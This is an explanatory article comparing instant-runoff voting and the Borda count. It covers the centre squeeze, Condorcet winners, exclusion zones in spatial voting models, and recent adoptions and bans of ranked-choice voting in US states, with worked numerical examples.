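# Instant-runoff voting and the Borda count: which rule elects the centrist in a polarised electorate?

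## How do the two rules count the same ballots, and who is the centrist?

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) and the Borda count both choose a single winner from ballots on which voters rank the candidates in order of preference. IRV, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first preferences, transfers those ballots to their next choice, and repeats the process. The Borda count gives a candidate more points the higher a ballot ranks them, and the candidate with the most points wins. The two rules can elect different candidates from the same ballots, for example when many voters rank a candidate second but few rank that candidate first. In an electorate split into two camps, that candidate is often the centrist, whose positions lie between those of the two camps.

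### One electorate and two counts

Suppose 100 voters choose among L on the left, C in the centre and R on the right, and rank them as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | L | C | R |
| 38 | R | C | L |
| 11 | C | L | R |
| 9 | C | R | L |

An IRV count of this 100-voter example starts with first preferences, the top-ranked candidate on each ballot among those still in the count. L has 42, R has 38 and C has 20. Nobody has a majority, so C, with the fewest, is eliminated. The 20 ballots that ranked C first transfer to their next choice, 11 to L and 9 to R, and L wins by 53 to 47. The other 80 voters all ranked C second, but those preferences are never counted, because a ballot moves to its next choice only after its current choice is eliminated. With more candidates, there would be more rounds of elimination and transfer.

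The Borda count uses every rank on every ballot. With *k* candidates, the candidate in place *i* gets *k* − *i* points, so with three candidates a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. C gets 2 points from each of 20 ballots and 1 point from each of the other 80, for a total of 120. L gets 84 points from first places and 11 from second places, for a total of 95. R gets 76 points from first places and 9 from second places, for a total of 85. C therefore wins by 25 points under Borda, despite finishing last in the first round of the IRV count.

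Another way to read these ballots is to compare two candidates at a time and count how many voters rank each one higher. C beats L by 58 to 42, since the 38 voters who favour R prefer C to L. C also beats R, by 62 to 38, since the 42 voters who favour L prefer C to R. This makes C the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other in head-to-head comparisons, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. IRV has therefore eliminated a candidate whom 58 of the 100 voters prefer to the eventual winner. Writers on voting call this a centre squeeze when it happens to a centrist caught between two stronger blocs.

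L led on first preferences from the start and won, but IRV can also miss the Condorcet winner when the early leader loses. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*. Of 480 voters, 180 rank A first, 170 rank B first and 130 rank C first. C is eliminated, 70 of C's ballots pass to B and 50 to A (the other 10 rank nobody else), and B beats A by 240 to 230. C is again the Condorcet winner and also wins the Borda count with 510 points, against 450 for A and 430 for B, so the IRV winner comes last on points.

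### Origins and present use

Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval officer, presented his points method to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770. The English lawyer Thomas Hare devised a transferable vote in the 1850s for electing several members at once, and around 1870 the American architect William Ware turned it into IRV by adapting it to contests with a single winner.

Few public elections use Borda's method. Slovenia uses it to fill the two National Assembly seats held by its Italian and Hungarian minorities. Nauru elects its parliament with a variant in which a first place is worth one point, a second place half a point, a third place a third of a point and so on. This gives first preferences more weight than Borda's method does.

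IRV is much more common than the Borda count. Australia and Ireland have used it since the early twentieth century (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg 2023, *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*). Australians use it to elect their House of Representatives, and the Irish use it to elect their president. In the United States, San Francisco began the modern run of adoptions in 2004, and Minneapolis and New York City followed. Alaska, Hawaii and Maine now use IRV for at least some statewide elections, and municipalities in 14 states use it for local ones, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting*. Not all of these places vote at the same time, and *FairVote news update* (Mantell 2026), published by a group that campaigns for IRV, counted 15 cities, counties and states using it for the 2026 elections.

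More states prohibit IRV than use it statewide. Ohio became the nineteenth to prohibit it in March 2026, a month after Indiana, and six states had passed bans in each of the two preceding years. Ballotpedia found that 17 of the 19 had a Republican governor and a Republican-controlled legislature at the time. *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting* (Skinner, 2026), compiled days before the November elections, lists the same 19 states. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Ranked choice voting prohibited* (2026), in force since June 16, cities with home-rule powers under the state constitution may still adopt IRV, but they lose their share of the state's local government fund if they do. Nevada's voters must approve a constitutional amendment twice. They backed one that would have introduced IRV in 2022 but rejected it in 2024, as ABC News reported in *Voters rejected historic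 election reforms across the US*.

Maine uses IRV in primaries and in elections for Congress and president, but not in general elections for governor or the state legislature, because the state constitution requires those winners to have a plurality of the votes. Legislators tried to avoid this requirement with a bill that described rankings as instructions for the tabulation and treated only the final round as producing a vote. In *Opinion of the Justices of the Supreme Judicial Court* (2026), issued on April 6, all the justices of Maine's highest court advised that the bill would still violate the constitution, though their advice is not binding. Alaska's highest court had upheld IRV in 2022 under a clause that Maine's legislators considered substantially similar.

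Alaska's voters have twice rejected repeal of the rule. They adopted it in 2020 together with an open primary, in which candidates of all parties appear on one ballot and the top four advance to a ranked general election. The first repeal attempt failed by 743 votes out of more than 320,000, according to *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount* (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's office, 2024). The second failed by a wider margin in November 2026. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) gives the unofficial count of November 13 as 53.52 per cent against repeal. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026), another FairVote publication, gives the full count as 54 per cent against and 46 for.

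An IRV count can end before any elimination, as it did in two of Alaska's three main statewide races in the same election. The new governor and new US senator both won majorities of first preferences, the senator with only 50.14 per cent in the certified results, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026). The third race, for the US House, went to transfers. Huang reports that the Republican Nick Begich led the independent Bill Hill by 47.5 per cent to 41.7 on first preferences and beat him by 51.35 to 48.65 in the final round.

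### Voters on a line

We can call C "the centre candidate" only if we assume that the candidates stand in some order from left to right. The spatial model makes this assumption explicit by giving every voter and candidate a position, here a point on a line, and supposing that each voter ranks the candidates by distance, nearest first. In one illustration, Tomlinson and colleagues place four candidates on a line from 0 to 1: A at 0.2, B at 0.3, C at 0.4 and D at 0.85. A voter at 0.5 ranks them C, B, A, D, while a voter at 0.1 ranks them A, B, C, D. A single line is a crude picture of politics, since it leaves out a candidate's competence or honesty, but it is less crude for the United States than one might expect. Tomlinson and colleagues cite evidence that an American's view on one issue, such as gun control, strongly predicts their views on taxes, immigration and abortion.

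The median voter is the one with half the electorate on each side. From left to right, the 100 voters in the example are the 42 who favour L, the 11 who rank C first and L second, the 9 who rank C first and R second, and the 38 who favour R. The two middle voters, numbers 50 and 51, are both in the group of 11, so they favour C.

Ballots from such a model are always single-peaked. This means the candidates can be ordered along a line so that every voter has a favourite (the peak) and likes candidates less and less as one moves away from it in either direction. Single-peakedness is a weaker condition than ranking by distance, because it doesn't restrict how a voter compares candidates on opposite sides of the peak. With three candidates, ballots are single-peaked exactly when nobody ranks the middle one last. The 100-voter example qualifies because no ballot ranks C last.

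The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in the 1940s that, when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the voters are ordered by their favourites from left to right, and call the middle voter's favourite M. In a contest between M and any candidate X further to the right, every voter whose favourite is M or someone to M's left prefers M, because M is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and X. These voters include the median voter and everyone earlier in the order, so they are a majority and M wins. The same reasoning with left and right swapped shows that M beats any candidate to the left. With an even number of voters, the proof still works if the two middle voters share a favourite, as voters 50 and 51 do.

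Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no Condorcet winner. If a third of the voters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. But single-peakedness is sufficient for a Condorcet winner, not necessary. In the 480-voter example of McCune and colleagues, all six orders of A, B and C occur. Every candidate is therefore last on at least one ballot and no left-right line fits the electorate, yet C beats both rivals.

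Studies of moderation use the Condorcet winner as their yardstick mainly because of Black's result. Ballots record an order of preference but not positions, so real ballots don't directly show which candidate stood nearest the median voter. If voters rank candidates by distance on a line, though, head-to-head comparisons identify that candidate. A Condorcet winner also nearly always exists in this kind of model; McCune and colleagues found one in more than 99 per cent of their simulated elections. Using this yardstick involves a value judgement that a majority's preference between two candidates should settle the matter, however mild that preference is. Someone who thinks a winner needs a solid core of enthusiastic supporters has a reason to reject it, and in the 100-voter example would object that only a fifth of the voters ranked C first.

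A polarised electorate here means one whose voters cluster in two camps with few in between, so that a graph of their positions has two humps. The distribution of voters can change the winner even if no candidate moves. With the four candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85 and voters spread evenly along the line, the first-preference shares are 25 per cent for A, 10 for B, 27.5 for C and 37.5 for D. Under IRV, B is eliminated first, and B's voters divide equally between A and C. A is eliminated next, all of A's voters move to C, and C wins with 62.5 per cent. C also wins when Tomlinson and colleagues concentrate the voters in the middle, but A wins when they push the voters towards the two ends.

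How polarised a real electorate looks depends partly on what a survey asks. According to McCune and colleagues, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz had earlier placed respondents to the Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey, by how strongly they identified with a party. In most states, respondents formed two clusters near the ends of the line. McCune and colleagues used the same survey but placed people by how liberal or conservative they called themselves, and typically found three clusters, one of them in the middle.

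### Three meanings of "centrist"

People use the word "centrist" for a candidate close to the median voter, a candidate whom nobody ranks last, or a candidate whom most voters rank second. In the 100-voter example, C fits all three definitions. The median voter ranks C first, nobody ranks C last, and 80 voters rank C second. So by any of these definitions, Borda elects the centrist in this example and IRV does not.

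These descriptions can easily fit different candidates. On a line, only the two outermost candidates can be last on a ballot, so with four or more candidates "never last" describes everyone in between, however far from the median. With Tomlinson and colleagues' four candidates and evenly spread voters, both B and C are never last. C is closer to the median voter, who stands at 0.5, but B is more often the second choice, on 47.5 per cent of ballots against 42.5 for C, because all of A's supporters and most of C's rank B second. A candidate can also be most voters' second choice and still be last for some. In the 480-voter example, C is second on 250 ballots and last on 60.

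The centrist is the candidate closest to the median voter, and the compromise candidate is the one whom most voters rank second and few or none rank last. These are often the same person, but a small change to the 100-voter example separates them. Suppose that nine of the 11 voters who ranked C first and L second swap the two, so that 51 voters now rank L first, C second and R third. The median voters, 50 and 51, now both support L, because once one camp has a majority, the median voter is in it. L is therefore the centrist by the median definition, despite still standing on the left of the field, and is also the Condorcet winner, beating C by 51 to 49. C remains the compromise candidate, ranked second on 89 ballots and last on none.

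IRV now elects L in the first round, with a majority of first preferences. Borda elects C, with 111 points to L's 104 and R's 85. IRV's winner is the centrist here if "centrist" means the candidate closest to the median voter, but Borda's winner is the centrist if it means the candidate nearly everyone can accept.

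## When does instant-runoff voting eliminate the centrist?

### The test with three candidates

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of first preferences for L, R and C. Suppose that every supporter of L or R ranks C second, as single-peaked voters do when C stands between L and R.

If *a* or *b* exceeds one half, the wing candidate with that share wins at once. If neither does and R comes last, all of R's ballots pass to C, who then has *b* + *c* = 1 − *a*. Since *a* is below one half, C has a majority and wins. The same holds with L and R exchanged. If C comes last, the final round is between L and R. So, leaving ties aside, C wins exactly when neither wing has a majority and *c* is greater than the smaller of *a* and *b*.

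This condition doesn't depend on second preferences, so C can lose despite being second on every wing ballot. In the 100-voter example, C was eliminated because C's 20 first preferences were fewer than R's 38.

C can lose in two ways. If L has a majority, L is the centrist by the median definition, so C has not been squeezed. A centre squeeze happens when neither wing has a majority and C still comes last.

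C always survives the first round with more than a third of first preferences, because another candidate must then have less than a third. C cannot win with less than a quarter, because C must beat the weaker wing while the stronger wing has less than half the vote. C and the weaker wing then have more than half between them, so C needs more than a quarter to be ahead. Between a quarter and a third, the outcome depends on how the wings divide the rest, and an even split is the worst case for C. With 28 per cent, C is eliminated if the wings have 36 each. If they have 47 and 25, the weaker wing is eliminated, its votes transfer to C, and C wins by 53 to 47.

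Instant-runoff voting can eliminate the centrist by a single percentage point. An example from the Center for Election Science, which promotes a different voting method, gives a conservative 35 per cent of first preferences, a liberal 33 and a centrist 32. The centrist would beat the conservative by 65 to 35 and the liberal by 67 to 33, but is eliminated first, and the liberal wins. If one voter in a hundred moved from the liberal to the centrist, the liberal would be eliminated instead and the centrist would win by 65 to 35. Electowiki's *Center squeeze* quotes Samuel Merrill, who wrote in 1984 that a centrist "squeezed by surrounding opponents" may get few first-place votes and lose under the Hare system, another name for IRV.

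Some supporters of IRV see merit in eliminating a centrist who has few first preferences. Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, report an argument by Robert Richie of the Center for Voting and Democracy, a group that campaigned for IRV, that a Condorcet winner may be a "wishy-washy" candidate with little first-round support. A candidate does need some core support to survive under IRV, but how much depends on how the wings split the other votes. C survives with 28 per cent when the wings have 47 and 25 per cent, but is eliminated with the same share when they have 36 per cent each.

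McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, point out that with single-peaked ballots and an odd number of voters, three candidates always fall into an order: one beats both rivals head to head, one beats a single rival, and one loses to both. An IRV winner must beat somebody in the final round, so a squeeze can only elect the candidate who beats a single rival. McCune and Wilson also prove that the winner never has the most last places. Nobody ranks C last, so L and R share all the last places, and whichever has more is last on a majority of ballots and would lose to either opponent.

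### Where the rivals stand

In the spatial model, first preferences depend on the positions of all three candidates. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and C stands at 0.5, the median. The voters who rank C first are those between the point halfway to L and the point halfway to R, so C's share of first preferences is half the distance between L and R.

| Positions of L and R | L's share | C's share | R's share | Result |
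|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | C goes out first |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 30% | 40% | 30% | C wins, 70 to 30 |
| 0.4 and 0.97 | 45% | 28.5% | 26.5% | R goes out, C wins 55 to 45 |

Only the wing candidates moved between these three elections. When the wings are at equal distances from C, at *x* and 1 − *x*, C's share of the vote is ½ − *x* and each wing's is ¼ + *x*/2. These are equal when *x* is 1/6, so C survives only if the wings stand further out than 1/6 and 5/6. Moderate rivals are therefore a greater threat to a centrist under IRV than extreme ones. The last row of the table is the positional version of the 47–25 split. L stands very close to C and takes a large share, but R is so far away that R is eliminated before C.

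The squeeze can also eliminate a centrist who belongs to one of the two camps. McCune and Wilson simulated electorates made of two equal bell curves. In one squeeze they describe as typical, the Condorcet winner shares the right-hand camp with a more extreme candidate, while the left-hand camp has only one candidate. The two on the right split their camp's votes, the Condorcet winner, who is nearer the median, comes last, and the more extreme candidate narrowly wins the final round.

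### More than three candidates

When candidates are arranged on a line, an eliminated candidate's ballots pass to the nearest remaining candidate on one side or the other. The centrist, C, therefore gains ballots only when a neighbour is eliminated.

Such a gain can decide the election. If voters are again evenly spread, with L at 0.1, a second moderate M at 0.45, C at 0.5 and R at 0.9, first preferences are 27.5 per cent for L, 20 for M, 22.5 for C and 30 for R. In a three-way race, trailing both wings would eliminate C. Here M is eliminated first, and passes 2.5 points to L and 17.5 to C. C now leads with 40 per cent against 30 for each wing, and wins by 70 to 30 whichever wing is eliminated next. C would have had those 17.5 points from the start if M had not stood.

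Transfers can also eliminate a centrist who leads on first preferences. Grofman and Feld spread voters evenly from 0 to 100 and put five candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. The candidate at 50 is the Condorcet winner and leads with 21 per cent of first preferences. The two at 29 and 71 have 20.5 per cent each, and the outermost two have 19 per cent each. The outermost two are eliminated first, and their votes transfer to the candidates at 29 and 71, who rise to 39.5 per cent each. The centrist gains nothing from these transfers and is eliminated third, so the winner is the candidate at 29 or 71.

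When several candidates crowd the middle, C may be eliminated before receiving any transfers. With candidates at 0.1, 0.42, 0.5, 0.58 and 0.9, C is the one at 0.5, has only 8 per cent of the vote and is eliminated first. The two nearby moderates are then tied at 24 per cent, just behind the wing candidates, so one of them must be eliminated next. The other inherits enough votes to reach 40 per cent and wins the final round with 66 per cent. IRV eliminates the centrist here but elects a candidate only 0.08 away.

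### The middle two-thirds

Tomlinson and colleagues proved that when voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the interval from 1/6 to 5/6 is an "exclusion zone" for IRV. This means that if any candidate stands inside the interval, the winner must also come from inside it, however many other candidates there are and wherever they stand.

The proof relies on IRV eliminating candidates one at a time. If any start inside the zone, at some point only one of them, X, remains. While X has rivals on both sides, the nearest two are below 1/6 and above 5/6, more than two-thirds of the line apart. X's share of the vote is half that distance, so it exceeds one third. At least three candidates remain, so another candidate must have less than a third, and X can't be eliminated next. The same argument applies each round until X has rivals on at most one side. X is closer to the centre than any of them, so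 more than half the voters prefer X, and X wins.

No narrower interval centred on 0.5 guarantees that the winner will come from inside it whenever it contains a candidate. If one candidate stands at 0.5 and two others stand just inside 1/6 and 5/6, the central candidate gets less than a third of the first-choice votes and each of the others gets more, so one of the others wins. A narrower interval would exclude both of them if they stood close enough to 1/6 and 5/6, and would then contain a candidate but not the winner.

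A candidate who is alone in the zone always wins, however many extreme rivals there are. So a centrist at 0.5 can lose only to someone else in the middle two-thirds. The wings that beat C in the table above were both in this zone, at 0.25 and 0.75. If nobody stands in the zone, the candidate nearest 0.5 wins. Tomlinson and colleagues also consider candidates positioned at random. The winner then lies outside the zone only if every candidate does, which happens with probability (1/3)<sup>*k*</sup> for *k* candidates, or about 3.7 per cent with three and 0.4 per cent with five.

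Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first preferences wins, has no such zone. Any candidate who isn't at the very end of the line can win if enough rivals crowd the rest of it, because the rivals split the other votes into smaller shares. Tomlinson and colleagues show that this holds for almost any distribution of voters, not only an even one. They note elsewhere that a far-right candidate could win a plurality election even with 99 per cent of voters on the far left, if the left had enough candidates.

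### How much polarisation the protection can withstand

When candidates stand at 0, 1/2 and 1 in an electorate that is symmetric but not evenly spread, the centrist, C, gets the voters between 1/4 and 3/4, and each wing candidate gets an outer quarter of the line. If each outer quarter holds more than a third of the voters, C has less than a third and is eliminated. With 35 per cent in each outer quarter, for instance, C is eliminated with 30 per cent, although C would beat either wing candidate by 65 to 35. The wing candidates are already as far from C as the line allows, and moving them closer could only take votes from C. A candidate at the exact centre is therefore eliminated against any pair of rivals on opposite sides whenever each outer quarter holds more than a third of the voters.

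Below it, IRV still has an exclusion zone, but the zone's width depends on the distribution. Write *F*(*x*) for the share of voters to the left of *x*, and consider a possible zone from *c* to 1 − *c*. The last moderate, at *x*, does worst when extreme rivals stand just outside both ends of the zone, and then gets

*F*((*x* + 1 − *c*)/2) − *F*((*x* + *c*)/2).

If this exceeds one third for every *x* between *c* and ½, the earlier proof still holds. When voters become denser towards the middle, the condition is hardest to meet at the edge of the zone, and it reduces to *F*(*c*) ≤ 1/6. The zone can then shrink until it covers only the middle two-thirds of the voters, who may occupy a fairly narrow stretch of the line.

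When voters thin out towards the middle, the centre is the hardest position to defend. The largest *c* that Tomlinson and colleagues' theorem allows is 2(*x* − 1/4), where *x* is the point with a third of voters to its left. Suppose each outer quarter of the line holds 30 per cent of voters and each inner quarter 20 per cent, spread evenly within each quarter. Then *x* is 0.292 and *c* is 0.083. The zone covers the middle five-sixths of the line, compared with the middle two-thirds when voters are spread evenly along the whole line, and it rules out only the positions of the outermost tenth of voters on each side. As the share in each outer quarter approaches one third, the zone expands to cover the whole line and no longer rules out any position.

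Past that threshold the guarantee reverses. With 40 per cent of voters in each outer quarter and 10 per cent in each inner one, IRV can't elect anyone between 0.417 and 0.583 if at least one candidate stands at or below 0.417 and another at or above 0.583. The earlier reasoning applies with the roles exchanged. The last remaining candidate on each outer side always has more than a third of the votes, so neither can be eliminated before the moderates.

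Tomlinson and colleagues call this level of polarisation "genuinely extreme" and doubt that modern democracies reach it, since more than a third of Americans identify as moderates. This is only partly reassuring, because the threshold depends on voters' positions on a line, and whoever builds the model has to choose what the ends of that line represent. For example, the party-identification model that McCune and colleagues describe placed strong Democrats and strong Republicans in the outermost fifths of the line. In a state where each group made up more than a third of voters, that model would put the electorate past the threshold, even if some of those voters called themselves moderates.

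The centrist can be squeezed out even when the electorate is nowhere near the threshold. The evenly spread voters in the table weren't polarised at all, and C still lost to wings at 0.25 and 0.75. More polarisation usually hurts the centrist further. In a theoretical paper, Atkinson and Ganz find that voters becoming more extreme has opposing effects, one of which lowers a partisan candidate's chance of winning, so the net result depends on how the electorate polarises. But they conclude that, under fairly general conditions, polarisation reduces a moderate's chance of winning under IRV and widens the expected gap between the winner and the median voter.

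### More than one dimension

The protection of the middle two-thirds depends on a candidate having at most two neighbours, but in a plane a candidate can have more. For example, voters might be spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, with C in the centre and four rivals each 0.44 from C in the direction of a different side. The rivals are almost at the edges, yet C gets 19.4 per cent of first preferences against 20.2 for each of them, and is eliminated first. On a line of length 1, two rivals must be within 0.33 of the centre for C to be eliminated first.

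Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025), in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting*, prove that when voters are spread evenly over a square, a cube or any other box of two or more dimensions, IRV has no exclusion zone smaller than the whole space. An exclusion zone is a set of positions that must contain the winner whenever it contains at least one candidate. Any such zone must contain the centre, because the centre beats or ties every other position head to head. They then construct a chain of elections in which the centre loses the first, each winner can lose the next, and the last winner stands in a corner, so the zone must contain that corner too. A corner can lose a two-candidate race to any other position, so the zone must contain every position.

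This result concerns guarantees and doesn't establish how often extreme candidates would win. The chain links many specially arranged elections, so it doesn't show that a corner candidate is likely to win against a field of moderates.

Some higher-dimensional spaces do have an exclusion zone, but it need not protect the centre. Tomlinson and colleagues construct one such space from a large triangle and a small triangle of voters at opposite ends of a long, thin strip. The large triangle holds about 61 per cent of the voters. If distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical gaps, all the voters in the large triangle prefer any candidate in the zone to any candidate in the far end of the small triangle. A candidate in that far end therefore cannot win if anyone stands elsewhere. The zone excludes the smaller camp's extreme but not the larger camp's.

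### Moderate compared with what?

Advocates of IRV say that it favours moderates. Critics say the opposite, and Tomlinson and colleagues quote Atkinson and Ganz's complaint in the newspaper *The Hill* that it is "biased towards extreme candidates and away from moderate ones". The two sides are mostly making different comparisons, and a single election can support both. For example, if voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and four candidates stand at 0.12, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.92, their first-preference shares are 31, 29, 21 and 19 per cent. Plurality elects the candidate at 0.12, who is outside the middle two-thirds. Under IRV, the candidate at 0.92 is eliminated first, which raises the candidate at 0.7 to 40 per cent. The candidate at 0.5 is then last and is eliminated, and the candidate at 0.7 wins by 59 to 41. IRV's winner is nearer the median than plurality's, but 60 per cent of voters would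 have preferred the candidate at 0.5 to the IRV winner.

Grofman and Feld proved that with up to four candidates and single-peaked voters, IRV elects the median voter's favourite whenever plurality does. With three candidates, a centrist who leads on first preferences reaches the final round and wins it. With four, the leading centrist could lose only if the first elimination lifted both remaining rivals above the centrist. The eliminated candidate would have to stand between those rivals, which would put the centrist at one end of the line. But a candidate at the end who is the median voter's first choice is also the first choice of everyone beyond the median on that side, and so already has a majority. Tomlinson and colleagues extend the result to elections where the centrist loses under plurality, showing that if voters are distributed symmetrically and rank candidates by distance, IRV's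 winner is never more extreme than plurality's with four candidates or fewer.

The guarantee no longer holds with five candidates because each of the centrist's two neighbours can then collect transfers from a candidate further out, as in the election with candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. Despite such cases, Grofman and Feld cite simulations by Anthony McGann in which IRV elected the Condorcet winner more often than plurality under almost every distribution of voters on a line. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, found that plurality performed much worse than the Borda count and that IRV gave mixed but generally intermediate results.

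Critics tend to compare IRV with rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) do so in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* and argue that the evidence undercuts reformers' hopes that IRV will remedy extremism. When voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the smallest exclusion zone is the single point 0.5 under a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, the interval from 1/6 to 5/6 under IRV, and the entire line except its two endpoints under plurality.

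## When does the Borda count elect the compromise candidate?

### The condition with three candidates

Take the same contest as before, in which L, R and C have shares *a*, *b* and *c* of the first preferences and every supporter of L or R ranks C second. IRV elects C when neither wing has a majority and C has more first preferences than the weaker wing. The Borda result also depends on how C's own supporters rank the wings. Let *r* be the share of all voters who rank C first, R second and L third. The other *c* − *r* of C's supporters rank L second. The average points per voter are then:

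- C: 2*c* + *a* + *b* = 1 + *c*
- L: 2*a* + *c* − *r*
- R: 2*b* + *r*

C outscores L when 1 + *c* is greater than 2*a* + *c* − *r*. The *c* on each side cancels, which leaves

*a* < (1 + *r*)/2.

By the same steps, C outscores R when *b* < (1 + *c* − *r*)/2. C wins if both conditions hold.

Both conditions hold when each wing has less than half of the first preferences, because neither *r* nor *c* − *r* can be negative. So Borda elects C in every centre squeeze of this kind, however few voters rank C first. Suppose 49 voters rank L first, 49 rank R first and two rank C first, one with L second and one with R second. Under Borda, C wins with 102 points to each wing's 99, but IRV would eliminate C in the first round.

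C needs some first preferences to win, though. If nobody ranks C first, then *r* is zero, and one wing has a majority unless the two are tied. With 51 voters for L and 49 for R, L gets 102 points, C 100 and R 98.

A larger field can remove this obstacle, because the other candidates may divide the first preferences so that none has a majority. The mathematician Donald Saari (2022), a leading advocate of the Borda count, gives an example in *Selecting a voting method* in which 100 voters rank five actors for an award. All of them rank an actor called Smith second, and their first preferences split 40, 29, 21 and 10 among the other four. Smith wins the Borda count with 300 points, 80 ahead of the runner-up. IRV eliminates Smith first and eventually elects the actor with the lowest Borda total of the five.

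With three candidates, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second place and none for a last place. A candidate's total is therefore the number of voters, plus the candidate's first places, minus the candidate's last places. This suits a compromise candidate, because having few last places can make up for having few first places. In the 100-voter example from the start, C had 20 first places and no last places, for 120 points. L had 42 first places but 47 last places, for 95 points.

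C's lead therefore shrinks quickly if wing voters start ranking C last. Each supporter of R who changes from R, C, L to R, L, C takes a point from C and gives one to L. C led L by 25 points, so if 13 of R's 38 supporters made this change, L would win by 108 to 107.

### Comparing the rules over all possible results

One way to measure how much more often Borda favours C is to consider every possible combination of *a*, *b* and *c*. The three shares add up to one, so each combination is a point in a triangle. At each corner, one candidate has all the first preferences. We assume that C's supporters split their second choices evenly, so *r* = *c*/2.

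C is the Condorcet winner when *a* and *b* are both below one half. The points where L has a majority form a smaller triangle at L's corner, with sides half as long as the full triangle's and therefore a quarter of its area. The points where R has a majority form a triangle of the same size at R's corner, so C is the Condorcet winner in the remaining half of the full triangle.

IRV elects C everywhere in that half except where C has the fewest first preferences. By symmetry, C comes last in a third of the whole triangle. But a wing has a majority in part of that third, so C would lose there anyway. This part is half of L's corner and half of R's corner, which together make up a quarter of the whole triangle. The centre squeeze therefore occupies 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of the triangle, and IRV elects C in 1/2 − 1/12 = 5/12 of it.

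Substituting *r* = *c*/2 and *c* = 1 − *a* − *b* into the condition for C to outscore L under Borda gives 5*a* + *b* < 3. L wins where 5*a* + *b* > 3, which is a triangle with corners at (*a*, *b*) = (1, 0), (3/5, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). This triangle covers a fifth of the whole area. R wins in another fifth, and C wins in the remaining three fifths.

| Method | Area where C wins | Area where L wins | Area where R wins |
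|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 5/12 (41.7%) | 7/24 | 7/24 |
| Condorcet winner | 1/2 (50%) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Borda | 3/5 (60%) | 1/5 | 1/5 |

IRV elects C less often than a Condorcet rule would, and Borda elects C more often. In 1/12 of the triangle, C is the Condorcet winner but loses under IRV. In another 1/10, a wing candidate is the Condorcet winner but Borda elects C. The assumption that C's supporters split their second choices evenly makes little difference. If they all preferred the same wing, the area where Borda elects C would fall only from 3/5 to 7/12, and the areas where IRV elects C and where C is the Condorcet winner wouldn't change.

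These areas would be probabilities of real elections only if C were as likely to have about 60 per cent of first preferences, with the wings on 20 each, as to have about 10 per cent, with the wings on 45 each. In a polarised electorate, *c* is usually small, so it is more useful to fix *c* and ask how evenly the wings must divide the rest. The next table gives the range of L's share for which C wins, again with an even split of second choices. Each range ends at a tie or at the limit of what is possible.

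| C's first preferences | IRV | Condorcet winner | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 40–50% | 37.5–52.5% |
| 20% | none | 30–50% | 25–55% |
| 30% | 20–30% or 40–50% | 20–50% | 12.5–57.5% |
| 40% | 10–50% | 10–50% | 0–60% |

A compromise candidate with a tenth of the first preferences can win under Borda, but only if the two camps are nearly equal in size. If L had 55 per cent and R 35, L would win under all three methods. Borda therefore may not elect the compromise candidate in a polarised electorate where one camp is clearly larger.

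### Overriding a majority

The Borda ranges in the table extend beyond 50 per cent, so Borda can reject a candidate whom most voters rank first. Suppose 100 voters rank the candidates as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | L | C | R |
| 40 | R | C | L |
| 5 | C | R | L |
| 4 | C | L | R |

C gets 109 points, L 106 and R 85. L has an outright majority and would win under IRV without transfers. Borda elects the compromise candidate over the centrist, as in the earlier example where 51 voters ranked L first.

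C outscores L because L's share is 51 per cent and, by the condition derived above, L needs more than 52.5 per cent when *r* is 0.05. The result depends on the five supporters of C who rank L last. If three of them had preferred L to R, L and C would have tied on 109 points, even though no voter's preference between L and C would have changed.

A candidate with a much larger majority can also lose. If 66 voters rank L, C, R and the other 34 rank C, R, L, then C beats L by 134 points to 132. A candidate with more than two-thirds of the first preferences always wins a three-way race, however the other voters rank the candidates.

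Foley and Maskin (2025), in a primer on electing Condorcet winners, appeal to a "majority will principle", which holds that the choice of a majority should prevail. A method always satisfies this principle only if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In the example, 51 voters prefer L to C and 49 prefer C to L, so someone who accepts the principle has a reason to object to electing C.

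Saari replies that looking at one pair of candidates at a time discards information. A candidate's Borda total equals the number of votes they would receive across all head-to-head contests. C gets 49 votes against L and 60 against R, for a total of 109. L gets 51 against C and 55 against R, for a total of 106. C has the higher total because it loses only narrowly to L and beats R by more than L does.

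But Saari's examples don't really test this reply against the majority objection. In one, 15 people choose a drink: six rank milk, wine, beer; five rank beer, wine, milk; and four rank wine, beer, milk. IRV eliminates wine and elects beer, while wine wins under Borda with 19 points to beer's 14 and milk's 12. Wine is also the Condorcet winner, as Smith is in the example with five actors, so these cases count against IRV but give no reason to prefer Borda to majority rule. In another of Saari's examples, with six candidates, the Borda winner loses one head-to-head contest by two to one, but every candidate loses at least one contest, so majority rule produces no winner.

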